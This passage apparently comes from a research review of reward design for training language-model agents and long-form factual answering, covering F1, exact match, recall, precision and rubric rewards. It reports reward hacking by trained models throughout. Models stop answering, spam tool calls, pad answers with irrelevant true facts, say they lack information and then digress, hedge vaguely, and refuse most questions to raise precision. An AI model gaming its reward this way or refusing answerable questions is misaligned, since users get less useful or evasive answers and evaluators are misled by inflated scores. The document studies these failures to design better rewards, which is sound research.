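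If the choice of reward made no difference, exact match would come last for all three seeds with a probability of 1/27, or about 4%. The chance that some reward would come last for all three is 11%, so the result is only suggestive. One exact-match run also recovered later, reaching 0.318 by step 310. That was higher than F1 with the floor for the same seed but lower than plain F1, which was at 0.352.

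Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match gave the small model too few distinctions to learn from. At the start of training, fewer than 5% of its answers matched exactly. If all questions were equally hard, almost 80% of the groups of five would contain no match, and the share would be higher if some questions were harder than others. Every answer in such a group scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Word F1 would still separate many of these answers by their partial overlap. The researchers did not record how often groups were tied, but the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients in all three seeds, as would be expected if many groups were tied.

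By this account, partial credit matters most when right answers are rare. A stronger model gets more exact matches in each group, so it should gain less from partial credit. The two 7B comparisons don't settle this, because F1 had its largest lead in *R1-Searcher* but lost in the Search-R1 experiment.

### Why the policy stopped answering

The F1 run in the Search-R1 experiment failed because the policy stopped giving final answers. When the average score fell sharply, the share of questions answered also fell, while accuracy on answered questions remained fairly stable. Xu and colleagues call this behavior answer avoidance and saw it in both model sizes.

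They attribute it to a tie in the reward, which is 0 for both a missing answer and a wrong one. Answering is still the better strategy, since any answer has some chance of earning more. But training adjusts the policy based on the outputs it happens to sample. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second network. If the prediction is 0.4, a wrong answer and a missing answer both fall short by 0.4, and the update makes both less likely. While the policy answers nearly every question, most of these reductions apply to answers, and some of the lost probability can move to giving no answer. Right answers have the opposite effect, but there are few of them on hard questions. Once the policy mostly gives no answer, nearly every sample earns 0, the prediction also falls toward 0, and the updates do little to make answers more likely again.

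The tie explains how a collapse can happen, but not why it happened with F1 in particular, since exact match has the same tie and gives positive rewards less often. Xu and colleagues also describe a collapse into refusals under exact match, in a run whose prompt required the model to write out its reasoning before every search. Exact match remained stable in their comparison of rewards, which used a shorter prompt that asked for searches and answers directly.

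Other F1 runs with the same tie did not collapse. Sun and colleagues gave no separate reward for answering and reported stable training. The plain F1 runs of Jayadas and colleagues also had no such safeguard, and they finished more often than the exact-match runs. On multi-hop questions, 22.8% of attempts ended without an answer after exact-match training, 12.7% after plain F1 and 5.0% after F1 with the floor. Among attempts that made two searches and finished, the exact-match model was the most accurate, at 38.6% against 37.8% for plain F1. It scored lower overall largely because of the questions it never answered. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows what triggers answer avoidance.

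There was no tie in *R1-Searcher*, because its formatting rules require a final answer between the tags and leaving it out would lower the reward by 2 points.

Xu and colleagues removed the tie with two small penalties:

$$R_{F1+} = R_{F1} - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer now earns 0.1 more than no answer, even when the policy never samples a right one. Answer avoidance disappeared, and the 7B model's average accuracy rose from 0.391 to 0.429, compared with 0.422 for exact match. The 3B model's average rose from 0.288 to 0.321, compared with 0.297 for exact match. At 7B, exact match still scored higher on two of the seven datasets. The researchers did not try exact match with the same penalties, so the results don't show whether the lead comes from F1 or the penalties.

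The penalty for silence makes every answer worth more than none, even one that is almost certainly wrong. The fixed penalty for errors does the opposite, making silence the better choice below some level of confidence. These tests cannot measure this drawback of the silence penalty, because all seven datasets consist of questions with a gold answer and a missing answer scores no better than a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing whenever it is unsure. The search penalty is also easy to avoid, since one search on any subject is enough.

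### The length of the answer and of the output

An agent's whole output includes its reasoning and search queries, and is often hundreds of times longer than its final answer. The matching rules apply only to the final answer. In studies that report "longer responses" under F1, "response" may refer to either the whole output or the final answer.

Xu and colleagues measured the length of final answers during the first 250 steps, before the collapse. The average was 2.85 under F1 and 2.42 under exact match, presumably in words or tokens, though the paper doesn't name the unit. The 90th percentile was 4 under F1 and 3 under exact match. Longer answers are expected under F1 because it gives partial credit, but the averages don't show what the extra words were. The whole difference in averages could come from hedging in about a fifth of the answers, if naming a second candidate takes two more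 words, or from slightly fuller names in many of them.

Song and colleagues instead plotted the length of whole responses, which were longest under F1 and shortest under exact match. Since their format allows only a short final answer between the tags, the difference must come mostly from the reasoning and searching. They take the longer responses as a good sign, because the F1 model was also the most accurate.

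The order was reversed in the 0.8B experiments. With the seed that Jayadas and colleagues trained longest, training with F1 cut the average attempt from 6,435 tokens to 3,694 and from 6.6 tool calls to 3.4. The exact-match model finished at 6,031 tokens and 6.2 calls, close to where it had started. No reward included a length term, but training cut off every attempt at 8,192 tokens, and an attempt that hit the limit earned 0 because it contained no answer. The limit may therefore have acted as a length penalty, which would have been weaker under exact match because most of the attempts that finished also earned 0.

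The three measurements don't support a general claim that F1 makes agents verbose. It may lengthen final answers by a fraction of a word. Its effect on the rest of the output depends on the model, the token limit and how often a finished attempt receives any reward.

### Lists with a discounted penalty

All these experiments assume that each question has one gold answer, and that assumption is often wrong. Zhang and colleagues had five search models answer 49,938 training questions 16 times each, then asked four other language models whether the evidence in each attempt supported its answer. They accepted an alternative answer if at least three of the four judged that the evidence supported it, and people who checked a sample of these verdicts agreed with 96% of them. About 19% of the questions had more than one valid answer, rising to 27.6% in MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. A reward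 based on the single official answer treats the other valid answers as errors.

They therefore trained their agent, A²Search, to list every valid answer. Its reward is a modified answer F1:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the format is valid but nothing matches} \\ 1 - \alpha(1 - \text{AnsF1}) & \text{if at least one answer matches} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the penalty for an imperfect list. At $\alpha = 0.2$, any list with a correct answer earns at least 0.8, however many wrong answers it contains. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the minimum is only 0.2. A well-formed but wrong answer earns 0.1, which is more than giving no answer earns. This removes the tie between the two that leads to answer avoidance.

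Suppose a question has one gold answer and the agent lists ten guesses that include it. AnsF1 is 2/11, or 0.18, and the reward is 0.836 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.345 at $\alpha = 0.8$. A single guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $0.1 + 0.9p$ on average, so the list of ten earns more if $p$ is below 0.82 at $\alpha = 0.2$, or below 0.27 at $\alpha = 0.8$.

An agent rarely knows that the right answer is among its ten guesses, so a more realistic example gives each guess its own probability of being right. The table shows the expected reward when these probabilities are 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%. Bold marks the best list length in each column.

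| Answers listed | Chance that one is right | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 | Plain AnsF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.550 | 0.550 | **0.550** | **0.500** |
| 2 | 70% | 0.683 | 0.637 | 0.543 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.740 | 0.660 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.763 | **0.661** | 0.457 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 87% | **0.767** | 0.651 | 0.419 | 0.290 |

Under plain answer F1, a second guess is worth adding only if its chance of being right is at least half that of the first. The required fraction falls to about 42% at $\alpha = 0.8$, 17% at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 8% at $\alpha = 0.2$. At low $\alpha$, the formula rewards almost the same behavior as containment, even though it includes F1.

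In training with $\alpha = 0.2$, the 7B model quickly learned to list several answers, and the number per question kept rising. At $\alpha = 0.8$, it gave close to one answer per question throughout, even though many questions had several. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.4, which kept the number moderate and stable. On the test sets, the finished 7B model gave one answer to 75% of questions and averaged 1.51 answers per question. The average was highest on MuSiQue, at 2.26.

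That is fewer than we would expect from the table for $\alpha = 0.4$. The model may have been fairly sure of its first answer to most questions, or training may have stopped before it learned which list length earns the highest reward. Listing more answers did not severely reduce its precision. Its answer F1 averaged 48.4% over four multi-hop test sets, compared with 44.4% for a model trained on the same questions with only the official answers.

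The agent also gains nothing by padding its list with synonyms, because each gold answer counts only once and the extra names lower precision.

### A fixed number of answers

Another way to prevent endless lists is to fix their length. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, ask the model for exactly $K$ different answers and reward it for the number that are correct. Precision is then the number of correct answers divided by $K$, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the gold list. Since the model controls neither denominator, rewarding precision favors the same answers as rewarding recall. With a single gold answer, the reward amounts to containment with a limit of $K$ guesses.

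They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three kinds of task and set $K$ to 3 for medical diagnosis. For comparison, they trained the same model to give one answer and then sampled it repeatedly. On diagnosis, the multi-answer model scored 0.79 on their measure of correct answers per set, against 0.62 for repeated sampling. On HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary evidence removed, the scores were 0.27 and 0.17. On programming tasks, the multi-answer model averaged 1.35 correct programs per set, against 0.98 for repeated sampling, and used fewer than half as many tokens.

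Covering more possibilities sometimes made the first answer worse. In diagnosis, the multi-answer model's first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the comparison model's single answer. In the HotpotQA task both scored 19%, and in programming the multi-answer model scored 49% against 29%. A reward that counts correct answers anywhere in the list does not depend on whether the model puts its best answer first.

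Puri and colleagues also tried a version in which the model outputs a confidence for each answer. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score, which extends the calibration reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* to lists. If only one answer can be right, the confidences must add up to at most 1. A reader can see, for example, which of three diagnoses has the highest confidence. Models trained this way gave about as many correct answers as those trained without confidences.

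The drawback of a fixed $K$ is that someone has to choose it in advance. If a question has one right answer and $K$ is 3, at least two of the listed answers must be wrong, even when the model can produce the right one. The model also has an incentive to give answers that differ only superficially. In the programming tasks, two programs count as distinct if their syntax trees differ, so a small rewrite is enough.

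### Tool calls

When an agent calls tools, its actions take the place of statements. *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions using tools that look up compounds or calculate their properties. Each question has a gold list of two to six calls (3.15 on average), and later calls often need a value that an earlier one returned. The model can take up to 16 turns before it has to answer.

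The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 100 steps under each of four rewards. They skipped the supervised training that normally came first so that any flaw in a reward would show up clearly. The first reward was recall, the share of gold calls that the model made with the right tool and arguments. The second was the F1 of the tool names, ignoring repeats. The third was the F1 of complete calls, with repeats counting as extra calls. The fourth gave equal weight to the F1 of tool names and the share of returned values that appeared word for word in the final answer.

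| Reward | Calls per question | Calls repeating a tool | Ended without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| F1 of tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| F1 of complete calls | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| F1 of tool names, plus returned values | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0.0% |

When trained with the recall reward, the model made almost six times as many tool calls as the questions needed. Its calls covered 98.25% of the required tools, but its precision was only 19.70%, counting both unneeded tools and surplus repeats as errors. Before training, recall had been 86.17% and precision 85.09%, so the model gained 12 points of recall and lost 65 points of precision. In 97% of cases it used up its budget without answering the chemistry question.

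This follows from the reward, since an extra call never lowers recall. If the model isn't sure it has found all the gold calls, it has a positive reason to continue. Even calling the same tool again can help, because different arguments amount to another guess. Giving a final answer earns nothing and ends the episode, so the model loses any remaining chance of a match.

The F1 of complete calls doesn't score the final answer either, but every model trained on it still wrote one. Once further calls are likely to lower the reward, the model does better to stop, which it does by writing an answer. Precision rose to 94.33% and recall to 89.98%. Compared with training on recall alone, recall was about 8 points lower and precision 75 points higher. The same reward also corrected tool overuse in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had overused tools before training. Its precision rose from 36.70% to 95.31%,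 and its recall also increased.

The F1 of tool names ignores repeats, so calling the same tool many times does not lower the reward, but only 0.6% of the model's calls were repeats. A reward can permit a bad habit without teaching it to the model, at least within 100 training steps. Under recall, by contrast, extra calls could produce additional matches.

Checking whether the final answer contained the values the tool returned did not help. Dariani and colleagues found that only 57% of the numbers in the answers matched the tool's output exactly, although 92% were within 1% of it. Exact matching therefore counted ordinary rounding as an error. Training under this reward was also the least stable of the three F1 variants. A containment check can be too strict about how the agent writes an answer, and it can also be too lenient about the surrounding text.

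The comparison with recall covers one model and one benchmark, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large difference. It is also the cleanest comparison of its kind, since the model, tools and questions were the same throughout. However, the benchmark's gold lists are unusually complete. When several sequences of calls would solve a problem, a precision term also penalizes valid calls that the list omits, just as scoring against a single official answer penalizes the alternatives that A²Search was trained to find.

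## Rewarding precision alone in long factual answers

Unlike search questions and tool tasks, a request such as "Tell me a bio of Leon Wildes" has no gold list, because nobody can list every fact that a good biography might include. Factuality rewards for long answers therefore usually measure precision but not recall. A model can earn more of this reward by making fewer mistakes, but also by saying less, keeping to safe generalities, or writing about a better-known subject.

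### Scoring an answer claim by claim

The precision of a long answer is the share of its claims that evidence supports. Scoring methods differ in which claims they count and which sources they use as evidence.

FActScore, the atomic-fact method of Min and colleagues, compares each fact with a single Wikipedia page, which can lead to mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of Lanny Flaherty that correctly said Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim counted as an error because it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. A later method, SAFE, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, discards irrelevant claims and searches Google several times for each of the rest. VeriScore, which followed SAFE, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. *Do Factuality Methods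 Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) explains that VeriScore has no relevance check because its developers found that SAFE's check also removed many good claims.

Zhao and colleagues also left out the relevance check in their own method, partly because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied. Leaving it out is reasonable for testing a finished model, but in training, irrelevant claims become more common if they earn credit.

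Speed also matters because training needs a score for every sampled answer. SAFE took 28 minutes per answer in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) ran VeriScore's steps in parallel and cut its time from two minutes to under five seconds.

### Recall without a reference list

Some evaluations replace recall with a target number of claims, $K$. If an answer has $T$ claims and $S$ of them are supported, its recall is $S/K$, up to a maximum of 1. Until $S$ reaches $K$, the F1 score is

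$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

This is the F1 formula from earlier with $K$ in place of the number of reference points. But $K$ is often the median number of claims that the tested models write, so it depends on which models are tested. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same set of biographies with different values of $K$, the untrained model's F1 was 0.442 at $K=5$ and 0.331 at $K=29$.

This version of recall also counts every supported claim, whatever it is about. Adding fifty facts about immigration law to a biography of an immigration lawyer would raise its recall. Chen and colleagues consider the measure semi-arbitrary and instead report the number of supported claims, which they call the level of detail.

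### Precision falls as answers get longer

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. The share of facts that were supported fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

They tested three explanations. The first was that early errors cause later ones, but when they put false details into the first sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8%). The second was that the model loses accuracy as the text before it grows, but a 200-word section on the person's career stayed about 92.5% accurate whether 100 or 400 words came before it. The third was that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to turn to less certain ones, as assumed in the eight-statement example. They conclude that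 this explanation is correct, because 400 words divided between two topics had 2 to 3 points higher precision than 400 words on one topic, such as early life.

The additional text in a longer biography is still mostly accurate. If the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and the facts are evenly spread, the other 400 words are about 89.5% accurate. A reward for precision alone favors leaving them out.

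### Shorter, safer or off the subject

Declining to answer is the extreme form of saying less. Amatya and colleagues tested a published model that its developers had trained to avoid false answers, using 500 short questions. After training, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the share it refused rose from 10% to 93%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

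A model can also fill an answer with statements that are almost certain to be true. *Core* (2024) found that popular precision metrics often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text.

A model rewarded only for precision can score well with correct facts that do not answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues found similar answers when they trained a model with the same kind of reward. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual precision. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa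 and scored 0.67.

### Meta's experiments with three rewards

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, designed a reward to prevent these shortcuts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{preferred to the base model's answer}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number of claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further claim add less to the reward. In the third, the bracket equals 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

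The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate its own most precise answers to 3,000 prompts. They then trained it with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, using about 4,000 prompts and four answers to each. The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
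|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

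Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but the judge preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term raised both precision and detail but lowered the win rate further. When the researchers examined these answers, they found that true but general statements, less relevant to the question, had inflated both numbers.

The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. At $\mu = 0.1$, winning the comparison adds as much reward as ten points of precision, so a long digression that loses the comparison pays off only if it raises precision by more than ten points. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so the main model doesn't use the detail term from the paper's three-term reward.

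The effect of the detail term is harder to interpret. At $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. An incentive this small probably did not cause the whole difference between the second and third rows, so some of it may be variation between training runs.

### Why the precision-only answers kept their detail

When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Based on the earlier derivation, we would expect this reward to produce very short answers instead, and they cite other work in which it did.

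The extra 1 in the denominator is one likely reason Meta's answers stayed long. A single true claim earns 1/2, while fifty true claims earn 50/51, or about 0.98. Ordinary precision would give both answers 1. Amatya and colleagues also point out that this term rewards making more claims when precision stays the same. Its effect on Meta's answers is an inference, since nobody has published the same run without the extra 1.

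The extra 1 probably isn't the whole explanation, because it matters much less in longer answers. This training started from a supervised model that wrote about 31 claims per answer, of which 17 or 18 were supported. With 17 supported claims out of 31, another claim raises ordinary precision if its chance of being supported is above 17/31, or 0.55. With the extra 1, the threshold is 17/32, or 0.53.

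Both thresholds are low, which may be the more important point. A model that makes many errors it cannot identify can still raise its precision by adding easy facts. Adding ten certain claims to this answer raises precision from 55% to 66% without removing any errors. The earlier example had only eight candidate statements, most of them doubtful, but a model writing freely has an almost unlimited supply of safe ones, so a reward for precision can lengthen an answer as well as shorten it. This would also explain why precision and the win rate moved in opposite directions.

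In the supervised stage, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but detail fell from 23.5 supported claims to 17.5. The researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest precision. This favors short answers because they tend to contain fewer doubtful claims, and an answer with only a few claims can reach a very high precision by luck.

A separate experiment used direct preference optimization on pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. The number of supported claims recovered to 25.7 and precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate was only 37.8%, so controlling for length did not keep the answers useful.

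To make training examples more precise without discarding so much, *Factuality on Demand* (2026) removes just enough low-confidence content to reach a requested share of correct facts. At the same level of factuality, a model trained on these examples gave more facts than the comparison models.

### All-or-nothing rewards and evasive answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found that models became brief and evasive when trained with a reward stricter than precision. An answer earned 1 if the evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with deductions of up to 0.2 each for bad formatting and for giving little information.

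Under this rule, every uncertain claim lowers the chance of earning the main reward, even if it is more reliable than the rest of the answer. If each claim is independently 95% likely to pass, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with twenty passes 36% of the time. The deduction for giving little information is too small to offset this. A bare answer that is certain to pass earns 0.8, so an informative answer has to pass more than 80% of the time to do better, which limits it to four claims at 95% each. Read literally, the formula also gives a refusal 0.8, because it contains no claims that could fail.

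The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B when the reward covered only the final answer, not the reasoning. The last two columns give the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were right and by the share that were wrong.

| Test set | Fully correct answers | Claims per answer | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 5.0% → 44.0% | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 11.8 → 2.5 |
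| LongFact | 38.0% → 74.7% | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

On the biographies, which were hard for this model, shorter answers mostly meant fewer errors. On LongFact, whose questions the model already answered well, it lost about five true claims for every false one it avoided. Refusals also affect the first column, because the trained models refused about 30% of the biography questions and the evaluation counts an answer with no claims as fully correct.

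The researchers tried two remedies. In one, a judge compared each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one, ignoring accuracy, but the number of claims hardly increased. The researchers suspect the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original model's long ones contained so many errors. The other remedy rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer, but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared on all three long-answer test sets.

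All-or-nothing rewards do not always have this effect. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues gave an answer a reward of 1 unless a verifier found that it contradicted the retrieved documents. Training cut the share of false claims in their Qwen3-8B model's long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model trained with VeriScore as the reward.

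Several differences could account for this. The reward did not penalize claims that the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted. The training also penalized the model for drifting from its original behavior, a penalty that Wang and colleagues had removed. Training stopped early if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

### Rewarding coverage as well

Wang, Yang and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, returned to the problem in *From Refuse to Richness* (2026). They had language models write a checklist of required and optional points for each question, then trained two models with several rewards, including an adaptation of Meta's. In the table, "grounded" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, and "coverage" is the score on the checklist.

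| Reward | Qwen3-4B: grounded | Coverage | Claims | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: grounded | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Grounding, detail and preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Grounding, checklist and preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
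| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

Rewarding grounding alone reduced coverage in both models. The adapted Meta reward restored the number of claims in Qwen but not in the Llama model, possibly because it used the all-or-nothing grounding score in place of precision. Doubling the supported claims from 9 to 18 adds only about 0.06 through the detail term, so the longer answer gets a lower reward on average if its chance of being fully grounded is more than about 6 percentage points lower. Both models improved on grounding and coverage together with the checklist, which gave each missing point a definite value.

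Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built their checklists from the model's own knowledge. Their method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each question from the model before training, extracts the claims and keeps those that Wikipedia supports. Removing duplicates and minor points leaves a checklist of about 11 facts. During training, one part of the reward measures how many of these facts the answer covers and whether it contradicts any. The other part comes from a separate model that estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Training requires no web searches, and computing the rewards took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

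Qwen2.5-14B was trained with different combinations of rewards. Recall in the table is the number of supported claims divided by a fixed target (32 for LongWiki and 64 for LongFact), capped at 1.

| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 | – |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 36.8% |
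| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding truthfulness alone makes the model too conservative. The LongWiki results fit this conclusion, since recall fell by almost half. On LongFact, however, recall rose slightly, but the model still lost most comparisons with the untrained model. Meta's precision-only run also produced more supported claims but answers that were preferred less often.

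Training with both rewards improved precision and recall on both test sets. The win rates are weaker evidence, because the judge was told to consider comprehensiveness as well as factuality. The model trained on the checklist alone won 95% of its comparisons even though its precision was slightly lower than the untrained model's. KLCF's checklist contains only facts that the untrained model produced in its eight attempts. Other claims can earn credit from the model that estimates truthfulness, but Li and colleagues designed the method to make a model state more of the facts it has already learned rather than teach it new ones.

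*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the ratio with a sum. Each correct claim adds 1 to the reward, and every claim, right or wrong, subtracts a fixed amount $\epsilon$. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is above $\epsilon$, whatever else the answer contains. This removes the incentive to cut good claims for being slightly less certain than the rest, but true but irrelevant claims still raise the reward.

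### What a reproduction confirmed

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce five factuality training methods, including Meta's. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. When they used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models in the same way, none was substantially better than the original model.

The reproduction is a weak test of Meta's method. It used 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual requests, compared with gains of about 20 points in the original. The number of supported claims fell by about a tenth on both. The reward barely rose during training, so the run cannot show what happens when a model learns to maximize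 it. The drop in supported claims therefore doesn't refute the idea that the extra 1 in the denominator encourages longer answers.

The study confirms that the reward gives credit for irrelevant facts. Answers with more of them received higher rewards, and the relevance term was too small to prevent this. The evidence that training taught the model to add such facts is weaker, because they were about as common before training. On biographies, a relevance filter removed 1.4 supported claims per answer from the untrained model and 1.1 from the trained one. On general requests, it removed 4.0 and 4.4 respectively. The trained model did exploit the reward in some answers, as the garden designer example shows.

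The results for FAITH, one of the other methods, show how misleading precision can be by itself. FAITH was trained on short answers, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision of any method on biographies but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. On general requests, its precision was 10.1% if answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% if they were left out.

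Amatya and colleagues also had two people check 300 claims. Where both agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim that the search fails to confirm counts as an error, so a precision reward also favors well-documented facts over obscure ones. The annotators agreed with 99% of the relevance filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so a reward that used this filter would penalize many relevant claims. Ryu and colleagues instead use a rubric to judge whether each statement is necessary, an approach that a later section covers.

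### Vague and hedged wording

A model can also keep its precision high by being less specific. If it is unsure when a bridge opened, "in the 1930s" is more likely to be right than "in 1932", and each counts as one claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) deliberately rewrites uncertain answers in more general terms. In tests on two sets of short questions, factuality rose as the answers became less specific. A correct decade is better for a reader than a wrong year, but it counts as much towards precision as the correct year, so a model has no reason to be specific when it is only fairly sure.

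Words such as "possibly" may also help by making a claim harder to refute or keeping it from being counted. The grading instructions that Wang and colleagues used in 2025 don't require evidence for opinions and disclaimers, so a sentence that the grader classifies as either cannot make an answer fail.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalizes excessive hedging. It counts expressions such as "possibly", "appears" and "might be", and reduces the reward for each one beyond a limit that depends on the caption's length. The limit leaves room for ordinary uncertainty.

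This is only indirect evidence about long factual answers. The experiments with precision rewards measure how many claims an answer makes, but not how specific they are, so a model could replace exact dates with decades and its precision and detail scores would stay the same or improve.

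## Why most rubric rewards measure recall

Most rubric rewards measure recall and leave out precision, while factuality rewards do the reverse. The reward rises with each rubric item the judge finds in the answer, whatever else the answer includes.

### A formula without a term for extra content

Most criteria in a typical rubric are presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, such as a diagnosis or a warning. If a rubric contains no other kind, the weighted sum is recall with some reference points counting more than others. The sum doesn't include the answer's other statements, so two answers that meet the same criteria earn the same reward, even if one is five times as long and half of it is wrong.

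The incentive is therefore the one derived earlier for recall, and the policy gains by writing until it reaches the length limit.

Many rubrics also have a few absence criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, such as an invented fact. If these criteria hold a share $a$ of the total weight, and the answer earns credit for each one it meets, the reward is a weighted average:

$$R = (1-a) \times \text{recall} + a \times \text{share of absence weight met}$$

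At $a = 0.1$, recall makes up nine-tenths of the reward.

### Why rubrics list what to include

In the second half of *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI argue that this imbalance is hard to avoid. An expert can list the facts, warnings and formatting an answer should have, but it is much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading, bloated, off topic or subtly false. Many of these faults appear only after training has changed how the policy writes.

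Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers, and these rubrics illustrate the difference. One question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference answer is a single sentence naming ethanol. The rubric has six presence criteria, including one for discussing solubility constants and one for additional examples or detail. A copy of the reference answer would meet only one of the six, though the question does ask for reasoning and examples, so the longer list is not unreasonable. The rubric has only one pitfall, a specific mistake about ionic compounds.

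The average question in both datasets has about one pitfall among seven or eight criteria. Pitfalls make up 13.1% of the medical criteria and 14.5% of the science criteria. These figures overstate how much the rubrics penalize what an answer includes, because some pitfalls penalize omissions. For example, one medical pitfall deducts a point for failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's acidosis too quickly.

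Instructions for writing rubrics can also favor recall. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 to write a criterion for every element of a perfect answer, including supporting details, and to avoid vague criteria such as "the response must be accurate". Both rules make sense, since a judge can check a specific point more reliably than general accuracy. But together they encourage long lists of desired content and rule out the broadest absence criterion. The instructions do warn against rubrics that only list things to mention.

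For their 2026 checklists, Wang and colleagues had two language models each write a list for every question and a third merge the two, to fill gaps that a single model would leave. Merging adds desired content that one list missed but does nothing about unsupported statements.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

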